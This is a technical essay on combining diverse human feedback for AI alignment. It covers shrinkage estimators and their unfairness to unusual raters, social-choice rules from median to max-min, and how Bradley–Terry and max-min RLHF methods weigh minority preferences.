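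If the true values follow a bell curve, the share of raters beyond the threshold depends only on the ratio of $V$ to $\tau^2$. The share is 1.4% when the noise variance is four times the variance of the true values, 8.3% when the two are equal, and approaches 15.7% as the noise goes to zero. More data reduces the noise and so increases the share of raters who lose, but each loses less because the rule hardly moves precise readings.

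A rater with a true value of 70 illustrates this. Let $\mu = 50$ and $\tau = 10$, and let single ratings have a standard deviation of 20. After one rating, $V = 400$ and the rule keeps a fifth of the rating's distance from 50. The rater's risk is 16 (variance) plus 256 (squared bias), or 272, compared with 400 for the raw estimate. After four ratings, $V = 100$ and the rule keeps half of the average rating's distance from 50, so the risk is 25 + 100 = 125, compared with 100. After 16 ratings the risk is 32, compared with 25, and after 100 ratings it is 4.3, compared with 4. Pooling therefore lowers this rater's risk after one rating but raises it after four or more.

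Rao obtains the same threshold for any fixed list of true values, not just a bell curve, with $\tau^2$ as their average squared distance from the mean. On any such list, the raters who lose are a minority. Each of them has a squared distance above $2\tau^2+V$, while the average over everyone is only $\tau^2$, so their share is below $\tau^2/(2\tau^2+V)$, which is less than half. If raters knew their own positions and voted on whether to shrink, a majority would always choose shrinkage, so the phrase about the tyranny of the majority is literally accurate.

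All of these shares assume squared error, which Rao regards as a convenience rather than a considered judgment of how bad errors are. Rao also compares the shrunk and raw estimates by how often each is closer to the truth. For $V = \tau^2 = 100$, shrinkage lowers the squared-error risk for a rater at 65 from 100 to 81, but the shrunk estimate is closer only 37.5% of the time. The raw estimate is closer whenever the reading falls between 50 and 70, and shrinkage lowers the risk by helping in the remaining cases, where the raw estimate can be far off. By this standard, about 28% of raters in the bell-curve example do worse with shrinkage, rather than 8.3%. A rater who fears an occasional large error should accept the shrinkage, but one who wants to be described accurately most of the time may have reason to refuse it.

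### Why the total may not settle the matter

Shrinkage pushes a rater's estimate in the same direction each time, whereas noise in the raw estimates pushes it up on some occasions and down on others. So although every method of estimation has winners and losers, shrinkage keeps producing the same ones. Rao imagines four regions that share a resource in proportion to periodic estimates of some characteristic. If the estimates are always shrunken, some regions gain at the expense of others in the long run. Similarly, a company that used shrinkage to re-estimate its users' tastes every month from a few fresh ratings would keep making the same users look more ordinary than they are.

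The choice of estimate also depends on its purpose. Rao's other example is a clinic that measures a patient's blood cholesterol and could report either the measurement or a version shrunk toward the population mean. The shrunken version has lower average error across patients, but it understates high values, and Rao argues that precision about large deviations should count for more in such a case. In the warfarin example, the pharmacists' low scores are similarly the ones a developer most needs to preserve.

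Raters also have a stronger complaint than patients because they often know how their views compare with other people's. A patient doesn't know their true cholesterol and might sensibly accept the rule that does best on average. The two pharmacists know that most people worry less than they do about mixing ibuprofen with warfarin, so they can predict which way the aggregator will move their estimates. Harsanyi's observer accepts the lower total loss without knowing which rater they will be, but that argument may not persuade someone who already knows which rater they are.

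Morris (2012) gives a guarantee that does cover every individual, but it averages each individual's risk over true values drawn from a normal distribution. By this measure, suitable shrinkage can be at least as good as the raw estimate for every individual, whatever the distribution's mean and spread. Morris illustrates this with data used to compare hospitals. The guarantee answers the worry that pooling might systematically make someone's estimate worse merely because that person's data are noisier or more precise than other people's. It doesn't help the rater at 70 in the example above, because the average includes more ordinary values that this rater might have had but doesn't.

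Rao (1975), in *Simultaneous estimation of parameters in different linear models*, proposed treating the decision maker's loss and the individual's loss separately and seeking a balance between them. Rao did not study the method fully, and a workable compromise already existed by then.

### Limited translation

No rule has lower risk than the raw estimate for every rater at every true value, so an aggregator that refuses to raise any rater's risk has to give up shrinkage. If it accepts a small increase, it can keep most of the gain from shrinkage. Efron and Morris (1971) noted that the Bayes rule has high risk when the true value is far from the prior mean, and proposed compromises between that rule and the raw estimate. Their method, limited translation, shrinks as usual but caps how far any estimate can move.

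The developer first computes the James–Stein estimate $\hat\theta_i$ for every rater, with the raters' average $\bar X$ as the target. The developer then picks a cap of $D$ standard deviations of the noise. If an estimate has moved no further than the cap from its raw value, it stands. Otherwise it stops at the cap:

$$\hat\theta_i^{(D)} = \begin{cases} \max\left(\hat\theta_i,\; X_i - D\sqrt{V}\right) & \text{if } X_i > \bar X \\[4pt] \min\left(\hat\theta_i,\; X_i + D\sqrt{V}\right) & \text{if } X_i \le \bar X \end{cases}$$

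Setting $D = 0$ gives the raw estimates, and a very large $D$ gives James–Stein. When each of the ten people in the warfarin example has scored the answer once, the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, so $D = 0.5$ allows each estimate to move at most 10 points. James–Stein moves the top layperson's estimate 9 points, from 90 to 81, and the other laypeople's estimates less, so the cap doesn't affect them. It would move the two pharmacists' estimates 22 and 19 points, to 32 and 39, but the cap stops them at 20 and 30.

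The cap works because the damage from ordinary shrinkage grows with how far it moves the estimate. If a rater is so far from the others that the cap always applies, the estimate is the reading shifted by a constant $D\sqrt V$. Its variance is still $V$ and its squared bias is $D^2V$, so its risk is $(1+D^2)V$. A cap of one standard deviation doubles this rater's risk, and a cap of half a standard deviation raises it by a quarter. Unlike the $k/4$ bound, this risk doesn't depend on the number of raters.

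Efron and Morris applied the method to the 18 batters, setting the cap by choosing a share $s$ of the expected savings to keep. For $s = 0.8$, the cap was 0.68 standard deviations. It lowered the maximum risk for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the raw risk, while keeping 80% of the savings in total risk. This is the main evidence that an aggregator can protect individuals without giving up much of the savings, because most of the danger to an unusual case comes from pursuing the last fifth.

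### Clemente and Munson

Roberto Clemente is the usual example of a player for whom shrinkage is unfair. He batted .400 in his first 45 attempts, and Efron and Morris already knew from other years that he was exceptionally good. James–Stein moved his estimate by 1.56 standard deviations, to .290, barely above the estimate of .286 for Frank Robinson. Capping the move gives him .334 if we keep 90% of the savings and .351 if we keep 80%. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, much closer to both capped estimates than to the James–Stein estimate.

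The intermediate estimates were also much better than the raw one, which complicates the view that shrinkage harmed Clemente. His raw average was .054 too high and the shrunk estimate was .056 too low, so shrinkage increased his error by only .002. The threshold derived above also suggests that shrinkage did him little harm. On the transformed scale, his later average was about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise above the group's, while a player would have to be 1.24 above it to lose in expectation, given the spread that Efron and Morris estimated. His case does show that an intermediate estimate can be more accurate for an unusual person than either the raw or the shrunk one.

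For Thurman Munson, however, the cap that was supposed to protect individuals produced a larger error than shrinkage without a cap. He had the second-lowest average of the 18 at the start and the second-highest afterward, and his error was the largest of all under every method. On the transformed scale, it was 2.17 for the raw estimate and 1.08 for the shrunk one. The looser cap raised it from 1.08 to 1.25, and the tighter one raised it to 1.49.

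Munson's result is consistent with the fall in maximum risk, because risk holds a player's true ability fixed and averages over the luck of the first 45 attempts. The cap lowers the risk for players whose ability is extreme. Munson's early average was extreme because of luck rather than ability, so his estimate needed a larger correction than the cap allowed. The rule can't distinguish a player like Clemente from one like Munson using the early averages alone, so any limit that protects the first also applies to the second.

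The other players don't settle the question either. The looser cap changed five estimates, improving those of Clemente and Max Alvis, who had the lowest average, and worsening those of Robinson, Frank Howard and Munson. Its total squared error was about 4.5, compared with 5.0 for uncapped shrinkage, about 5.8 for the tighter cap and 17.56 for the raw averages. With 18 players, the differences among the capped and uncapped versions could easily be luck.

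For human feedback, the case for a cap therefore depends on why some raters' ratings are extreme. A cap protects these raters if most of them hold unusual views, but it preserves their mistakes if most of them gave too few ratings or misread the question. More ratings from the same people would show which explanation is right, as Clemente's earlier seasons did for him.

### Later rules that bound individual error

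Raters often score several qualities at once, such as accuracy, tone and safety. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend the cap to this case. They measure how far a rater's set of scores is from the average set, allowing for the usual spread and correlation of the scores. Up to a distance $c$, the rater gets the ordinary shrunk estimate. Beyond $c$, the rater gets a weighted average of the shrunk and raw estimates, where the weight on the shrunk estimate is $c$ divided by the distance. This would also protect a rater whose scores are ordinary on each quality but unusual in combination.

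In their illustration with three qualities, the statistician gives up 10% of the savings. In return, the risk for raters far from the average levels off, whereas under ordinary shrinkage it keeps growing with the squared distance.

These rules still take the plain average as their target and use the whole pool to set the amount of shrinkage, so a few outliers can affect everyone else's estimate. Without the pharmacists, the eight laypeople's warfarin scores differ by less than expected from noise alone, and James–Stein with a nonnegative factor would give all eight the same estimate, 80. With the pharmacists in the pool, the target drops to 67 and the rule removes only 39% of each score's distance from it.

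Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, address both problems. In the simplest version of their method, the aggregator chooses a center $m$ and all the estimates together to minimize

$$\sum_i\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\theta_i - X_i)^2 + \lambda\,|\hat\theta_i - m|\right]$$

The first term penalizes departures from a rater's own data, and the second penalizes departures from the center. Because the second penalty grows in proportion to the distance rather than to its square, it pulls every estimate toward the center with the same force, however far away the estimate is. The solution moves each raw value toward the center by $\lambda$, or all the way if the distance is smaller than that, so no estimate ends up more than $\lambda$ from its raw value. The center is a *Huber estimate*, a kind of average that limits the influence of any single raw value, even an outlier.

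With $\lambda = 10$, the center of the ten warfarin scores is 77. The table compares the results for five of the raters, assuming each gave one score.

| Rater | Raw score | James–Stein | James–Stein, 10-point cap | Robust multi-task, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest layperson | 90 | 81 | 81 | 80 |
| Middle layperson | 80 | 75 | 75 | 77 |
| Lowest layperson | 70 | 69 | 69 | 77 |
| Pharmacist | 20 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
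| Pharmacist | 10 | 32 | 20 | 20 |

The pharmacists do equally well under the last two rules. The multi-task rule completely pools seven of the eight laypeople, which helps if their differences are noise but hurts if the person at 70 really was less impressed.

Duan and Wang prove an error bound for each rater separately. They assume that most raters have true values close to a common one, while the rest, the outliers, could have any values. With high probability, every outlier's error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{(\log n)/q}$, where $n$ is the number of raters and $q$ the number of ratings from each. The largest raw error is typically of the same order, so even an outlier's error is at most about a constant times that of the worst raw estimate. The raters near the common value get smaller errors if the group is tight and outliers are few. The bound holds even if someone has corrupted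 the outliers' data, and the developer needn't know in advance who the outliers are.

The theorem is less useful for setting the cap. It uses $\lambda = 6\sqrt{2(\log n+t)/q}$, in standard deviations of a single rating, where $e^{-t}$ bounds the chance of failure. For ten raters with four ratings each and $t = 2$, this is 8.8 standard deviations, or 176 points on a 100-point scale. The rule would then give everybody the plain average, which protects nobody. A developer would have to tune $\lambda$, and each rater's protection would depend on the value chosen.

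Another way to limit the damage is to make the amount of shrinkage depend on the rater's own reading. Hjort's *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, from the early 1990s, compares rules for estimating a value suspected to be near zero from a single reading with a noise variance of 1. One is an empirical Bayes rule that multiplies the reading $Z$ by $Z^2/(1+Z^2)$, which halves a reading of 1 but takes only 6% off a reading of 4. Hjort also considers a capped rule, which moves each reading toward zero by at most 0.502, and a smooth version in which the move approaches 0.502 gradually.

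| Rule | Risk if the true value is zero | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Always report zero | 0 | Unlimited |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.47 | 1.252 |
| Empirical Bayes, averaging over possible spreads | 0.37 | 1.476 |
| Capped at 0.502 | 0.42 | 1.252 |
| Smoothly capped at 0.502 | 0.63 | 1.252 |

An aggregator can cap the increase in any rater's risk at about 25% and still cut the risk by more than half for raters at the common value. Allowing an increase of 48% reduces their risk relatively little further. After "several days of conscientious staring at hundreds of risk functions," Hjort prefers the simple empirical Bayes rule and the two capped ones. These figures take the common value as known and use no information from other raters about the spread, so a real pool would give somewhat different numbers.

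A developer may also use the same ratings for several purposes, and the best amount of shrinkage for one can be wrong for another. For example, the sum or difference of shrunk estimates isn't necessarily a good estimate of the sum or difference of the true values. In such cases, Rao advises keeping the raw estimates on record, with an estimate of their noise variance, and leaving any adjustment to whoever uses them. A company that followed this advice could shrink the estimates when forecasting the average error over all its users, and use the pharmacist's own score when tailoring a chatbot to the pharmacist.

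## One verdict for everyone: the sum of losses or the worst-off rater

A developer can give the pharmacist and the laypeople different chatbots only if it can afford to tailor them. Otherwise it needs one verdict for everyone, and better estimates of the raters' values wouldn't determine what that verdict should be. Suppose, to begin with, that the developer knows every rater's true value exactly.

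### Nine raters at 40 and one at 90

Ten raters say how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 (answer everything) to 100 (always refer the person to a doctor). The ideal setting is 40 for nine of them and 90 for the tenth. The developer must choose one setting, and each rater's loss grows with the distance between that setting and their ideal.

| Setting | Total squared loss | Total absolute loss | Largest distance |
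|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (median) | 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 (mean) | 2,250 | 90 | 45 |
| 65 (midpoint) | 6,250 | 250 | 25 |

The median has the smallest total absolute loss because moving from 40 to 41 adds a point of loss for each of nine raters and reduces the tenth's by only one. Under squared loss, each further point of distance adds more loss the farther away a rater already is, so the tenth rater raises the minimizer to the mean, 45, where nine distances of 5 balance one distance of 45. The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest ideals. With 999 raters at 40 and one at 90, the mean would be 40.05 and the midpoint would still be 65.

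There are also settings in between. If each loss is the distance raised to a power $p$ above 1, the total is smallest at

$$40 + \frac{50}{1+9^{1/(p-1)}}$$

The value that minimizes the sum is 45 for $p=2$ and 52.5 for $p=3$, and it approaches 65 as $p$ grows. A developer who thinks the mean gives the tenth rater too little weight can therefore choose a larger $p$ and still minimize a sum of losses.

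All of this assumes that raters report honestly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three evaluators whose honest scores for a response are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first evaluator can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, and no evaluator can move a median closer to their honest score by misreporting.

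In the medical example, the tenth rater could raise the mean to 46 by reporting 100 instead of 90. The other nine could then lower it to 40, the median, by reporting about 33. The midpoint is even easier to manipulate. If the tenth rater reports 100, any one of the others can bring the setting down to 50 by reporting 0, whereas honest reports would put it at 65. So the midpoint may protect the tenth rater much less than the table suggests.

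### When shrinkage moves the verdict

In practice the developer has noisy estimates of the ideals, perhaps already shrunk toward a common value. If every rater's data are equally precise, averaging the shrunk estimates gives the same common verdict as averaging the original ones. This is because each estimate keeps the same fraction of its distance from the grand mean, and those distances add up to zero.

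It does change when some raters supply more data than others. Suppose half the raters have a true value of 60 and the other half 40, so the variance of the true values is $\tau^2 = 100$. The noise variance is 25 for the raters at 60 and 100 for those at 40. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, this corresponds to 16 ratings from each rater at 60 and four from each rater at 40.

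Raj's method for correcting each rater's scale shrinks toward a mean that weights raters by $1/V_i$. Here that mean is

$$\frac{60/25 + 40/100}{1/25+1/100} = 56$$

Each estimate keeps a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V_i)$ of its distance from 56, which is 0.8 for the prolific raters and 0.5 for the others. The prolific raters' estimates now average $56 + 0.8 \times 4 = 59.2$, and the others' average $56 - 0.5 \times 16 = 48$. The average over all raters rises from 50 to 53.6, and the prolific half now has 68% of the influence on it.

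Other targets reduce the shift but don't remove it. Shrinking toward the plain mean of 50 gives an average of 51.5, and weighting raters by $1/(\tau^2+V_i)$, the usual choice when the true values vary, gives 52.3. The shift would average out to zero if prolific raters held the same views as everyone else, but people who label data for a living may well differ from those who occasionally click a feedback button.

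Raj uses the shrunk values to predict each rater's own scores. None of this matters for that purpose, but it does if a developer then averages the shrunk values. Conitzer and colleagues discuss *anonymity*, the standard democratic requirement that the result stay the same when two voters swap ballots. The average of 53.6 violates it, because the verdict would change if a prolific rater and an occasional one swapped opinions. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the requirement should apply to AI feedback, where some evaluators may deserve more weight for their experience. Extra weight for precision would also make sense if all the raters were trying to measure the same fact. For a compromise between the raters' values, the simple remedy is to average the raw estimates. With 100 raters, that average has a standard error of only 0.8 points, so shrinkage could remove very little noise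 and would add 3.6 points of bias.

### The claim of the worst-off

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi's observer is in a similar position, but Rawls gave his choosers no probabilities. He argued that people should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best when they can't say how likely each place is, care little for gains above a decent minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. Applied to distances from raters' ideals, this rule gives 65, which is no more than 25 points from any rater's ideal.

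These conditions fit the example badly. The developer can count the raters, and a chatbot that is 45 points too relaxed for someone's taste doesn't make their life intolerable. Rawls meant the rule to apply to a society's basic institutions and how they distribute goods such as rights and income. He later wrote that it wasn't meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients. His argument is stronger when a setting could do someone grave harm. If the tenth rater is recovering from an eating disorder and the developer is deciding how freely the chatbot gives out diet plans, the worst position may be very bad.

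Without relying on a veil of ignorance, T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a principle is unacceptable if someone could reasonably reject it, and that people may object only on their own behalf. Philosophers often call this the complaint model, because it compares the strongest individual complaint against each option, and small complaints can't add up to a large one. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No single viewer's complaint is as strong as Jones's, so the station should rescue him however many people are watching.

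Whether this favors 45 or 65 depends on how one measures a rater's complaint. If a complaint is the distance from one's ideal, the tenth rater's complaint against 45 is 45 points and nobody's complaint against 65 exceeds 25, so 65 is better. If it is instead what a rater loses compared with the alternative, the tenth rater loses 20 points if the developer picks 45, and each of the other nine loses 20 points if the developer picks 65. The complaints are then equal, and Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break such ties, which favors 45. Under squared loss, this second measure gives the tenth rater a complaint of 1,400 and each of the others a complaint of 600, which favors 65 again.

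A utilitarian would reply that those nine losses of 600 total 5,400, nearly four times the tenth rater's gain. If being 45 points from one's ideal is much worse than these figures suggest, the developer should use a steeper loss, such as the cubic one that gives 52.5. The utilitarian can accept any loss that reflects how much people mind an error, but not a rule that ignores how many people mind it. Such a rule would leave 999 raters with a 25-point error so that one rater is 25 points closer to their ideal than if the 999 got their way.

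We also can't tell from an ideal of 90 how much the rater cares. The rater may have a medical history that makes the issue urgent, or may have picked a high number without much thought. The midpoint gives the most extreme rater half the say either way. So the case for minimizing the worst-off rater's loss is strongest when the developer can measure harm, rather than how far the verdict is from each rater's ideal, and when the most extreme rater represents a group rather than one person who answered carelessly.

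### What pooled comparisons measure

Developers usually have raters' comparisons rather than their ideals. Suppose the same ten people compare the settings 40, 45 and 65, and each always picks the one closer to their ideal. Then 40 beats each alternative nine times out of ten, so a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. The tenth rater would pick 65 over 40 whether their ideal were 60 or 90, so that vote doesn't measure how far 40 is from their ideal. Although training minimizes a loss summed over all comparisons, the top-ranked setting here is the median ideal, 40, rather than the mean, 45.

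Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's identity is the obvious example. Pooled training deals with hidden context by ranking by Borda score. They illustrate the effect with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

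Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units but loses four out of five comparisons. If users had instead given numerical ratings that matched their utilities, least-squares regression would have estimated the average utility, and mentioning the grant would have scored higher. So even someone who cares only about total utility has reason to object to pooled comparisons.

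Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of answer $a$ to a rater with hidden context $z$, then

$$\text{Borda}(a) = E_z\left[F_z(u(a,z))\right]$$

where $F_z$ turns a utility into its percentile among all the answers, as that rater sees them. Percentiles flatten extremes. An answer that a rater likes best gets the same top percentile whether the rater finds it slightly or vastly better than the next one. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

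The Borda score can also change its winner when a near-duplicate answer is added. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters ranked three answers A, B, C and the rest B, C, A, the fit put B first. C comes right after B in both rankings and might only paraphrase it. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, which matters because language models produce many versions of the same answer. A proposed correction gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer must then decide how to measure similarity.

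Many developers also reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training, treating the minority votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so using majority labels changes the winner from B to A.

When every rater prefers one answer to another, both rules rank it higher, provided the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to generalize, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem for models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, every rater can prefer one answer while the fitted model ranks the other higher, which is wrong no matter whose loss should count.

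Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response, which makes the disagreement visible. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Using a low percentile in effect scores a response as its harshest judges would, so the method can take account of the worst-off raters without knowing who they are.

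### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, pursue the goal directly. They take their rule from the egalitarian principle in Amartya Sen's work on social choice, that society should maximize the lowest utility anyone receives. In their version, "anyone" is a group $u$ of raters with its own reward model $r_u$, and the language model $\pi$ should achieve

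$$\max_\pi \min_u E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]$$

with the usual penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

The groups aren't known in advance, so the method repeatedly assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, then refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it. Once the groups are stable, each round of training identifies the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that group's reward.

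In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences and trained a single reward model on mixtures of both groups' feedback. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that this model predicted correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
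| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A group that makes up a third of the raters already fares slightly worse than it would with coin flips. One would expect this if pooled comparisons behave like a median, since the majority decides every contested pair.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2, for three such pairs of groups, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's from each group's point of view. With a 10:1 mixture and a single reward model, the minority groups preferred the new answers 45% to 46% of the time. Max-min training raised this to between 56% and 60%, and the majority groups did slightly better too. Balancing the two groups in the data raised it to between 52% and 54% for the minorities, a large part of the gain. With only about 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of around 7 points. The minorities improved in all three pairs, but the advantage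 of max-min training over balanced data could be luck.

A smaller experiment with GPT-2 suggests why the majority lost nothing. In that experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted movie reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive, long reviews, and max-min training produced positive, short ones. A review can be both positive and short, so the two preferences didn't conflict, and standard training had neglected the minority's. The medical raters' preferences do conflict, because moving closer to 90 means moving further from 40.

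Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reward a group loses under a single reward model, compared with a model trained for that group alone. The bound, which they call an impossibility result, rises as the group gets smaller and more distinctive. But any common verdict leaves some such gap when ideals conflict, and max-min training only divides it differently. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training amounts to training on a weighted sum of rewards with the least favorable weights. For the medical raters under squared loss, these weights give the tenth rater as much weight as the other nine combined, which makes the weighted mean 65.

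A more serious difficulty is that the method compares reward levels across groups. Raters' comparisons determine only the differences between a group's scores, so a developer could add 10 to all of one group's scores, and that group would no longer be the worst-off. The developer could set each group's zero at its average reward under the starting model, but the worst-off group would then be the one that has gained least from training, which may not be the one that is worst served.

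*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing prediction losses, which depend only on differences between scores. The method trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses. After each step, it raises the sampled group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with that group's loss, so groups the model fits badly have more influence on later steps.

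They tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, the model had to prefer the country's most common answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the worst-off country's loss and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to the two countries on which the model already did worse before this stage of training.

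The prompts named the country, though, so the model could learn a different answer for each and nobody had to accept a common verdict. The countries competed for the capacity of a small, 2-billion-parameter model. A large prediction loss is also a poor sign of who is badly off. A group whose members choose at random has an average loss of at least 0.69 (ln 2), whatever the model does. The method would keep raising such a group's weight without being able to help it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case goal may be too conservative and offer a version that balances it against the average, but they leave the choice of balance open.

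Both methods require several answers from each rater, or a label for the rater's group. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first response is better for the worst-off raters. If each rater makes a single comparison, the developer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the different types of raters.

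### How much average utility comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far training on comparisons can fall short even by the utilitarian standard. It defines a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

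They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number $\beta$ multiplies the gap between two utilities. The larger $\beta$ is, the more decisive users are. Given unlimited users with one comparison each and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

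while ranking by Borda score guarantees at most $D^2$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More decisive users make the problem worse. How often people pick an answer reveals how much they prefer it when they choose erratically, but if they always pick their favorite, a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one.

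The proof of the lower bound uses a population much like the one in the Pell Grant example. When $\beta=5$, about 2.5% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. A's average utility is then about 0.025, and every other answer's is about 0.01. But A wins half of its comparisons, like every other answer, because the minority's near-certain votes for A exactly offset the majority's slight preference against it. With one comparison from each user, the data don't distinguish A from the other answers.

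Standard training can do far worse than the table suggests, because it also limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, in which most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the trained model has to choose between those two. The distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. The construction depends on a large mismatch between the answers users compared and the answers the model tends to give, and Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion can get without one.

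Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that uses no reward model, achieves the optimal value $D$ with or without the limit on movement. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in head-to-head votes, averaged over the users. When one answer beats every other by a majority and nothing limits the model's movement, the mixture is that answer alone. In the A, B, C example that answer is A, with or without the near-duplicate. For the medical raters it is a setting of 40, the worst of the three settings for the tenth rater. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method is optimal for average utility in the worst case, but they guarantee nothing for any individual user.

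### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that some rule always combines the feedback, so developers should choose it deliberately. They recommend using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each elect a different winner.

They suggest two places to insert an explicit rule. The developer can ask a jury to rank the answers to each prompt and combine the rankings before training the reward model. Or the developer can train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would score any answer, simulate scores for a representative sample of the people affected, and combine those scores. The second method can use the average, the minimum or anything in between, and can give weight to groups that seldom volunteer as raters,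 but it depends on the predictions being equally accurate for everyone.

An experiment with AI judges suggests that some raters may be harder to predict than others. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges score answers on qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. They then trained an aggregator to predict the scores of 14 simulated people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. It explained 57.8% of the variance in those scores, while a plain average of the judges explained 49.8%. When they trained a separate aggregator for each simulated person, the share ranged from 69% for a student to 44% for the child. The judges' scores thus contain much better information about some people than about others, and no way of combining them can fully correct that.

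Sprejer and colleagues got their best result, about 70%, by predicting the average of all 14 simulated people's scores instead of the score of one person drawn at random. Averaging removes the disagreement from the target, so the aggregator looks more accurate without serving anyone better. The harmlessness judge was among the least influential. An aggregator that minimizes squared error gains little accuracy from using that judge if the simulated people rarely based their scores on harm.

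A single model can sometimes avoid imposing one verdict on everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, a *steerable* one adopts a particular perspective on request, and a *distributional* one gives each answer about as often as some population does. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives at once, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steering.

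For the medical raters, a distributional model would use a setting of 40 nine times out of ten and 90 otherwise. Its expected total absolute loss is 90, the same as for a constant setting of 45, but its expected total squared loss is 4,500, twice that of the constant setting. Proportional answers represent the raters' opinions faithfully but are a poor compromise for anyone who minds large errors. An Overton answer suits a question about politics better than a decision about whether to refuse a request, because the model can't both refuse and comply.

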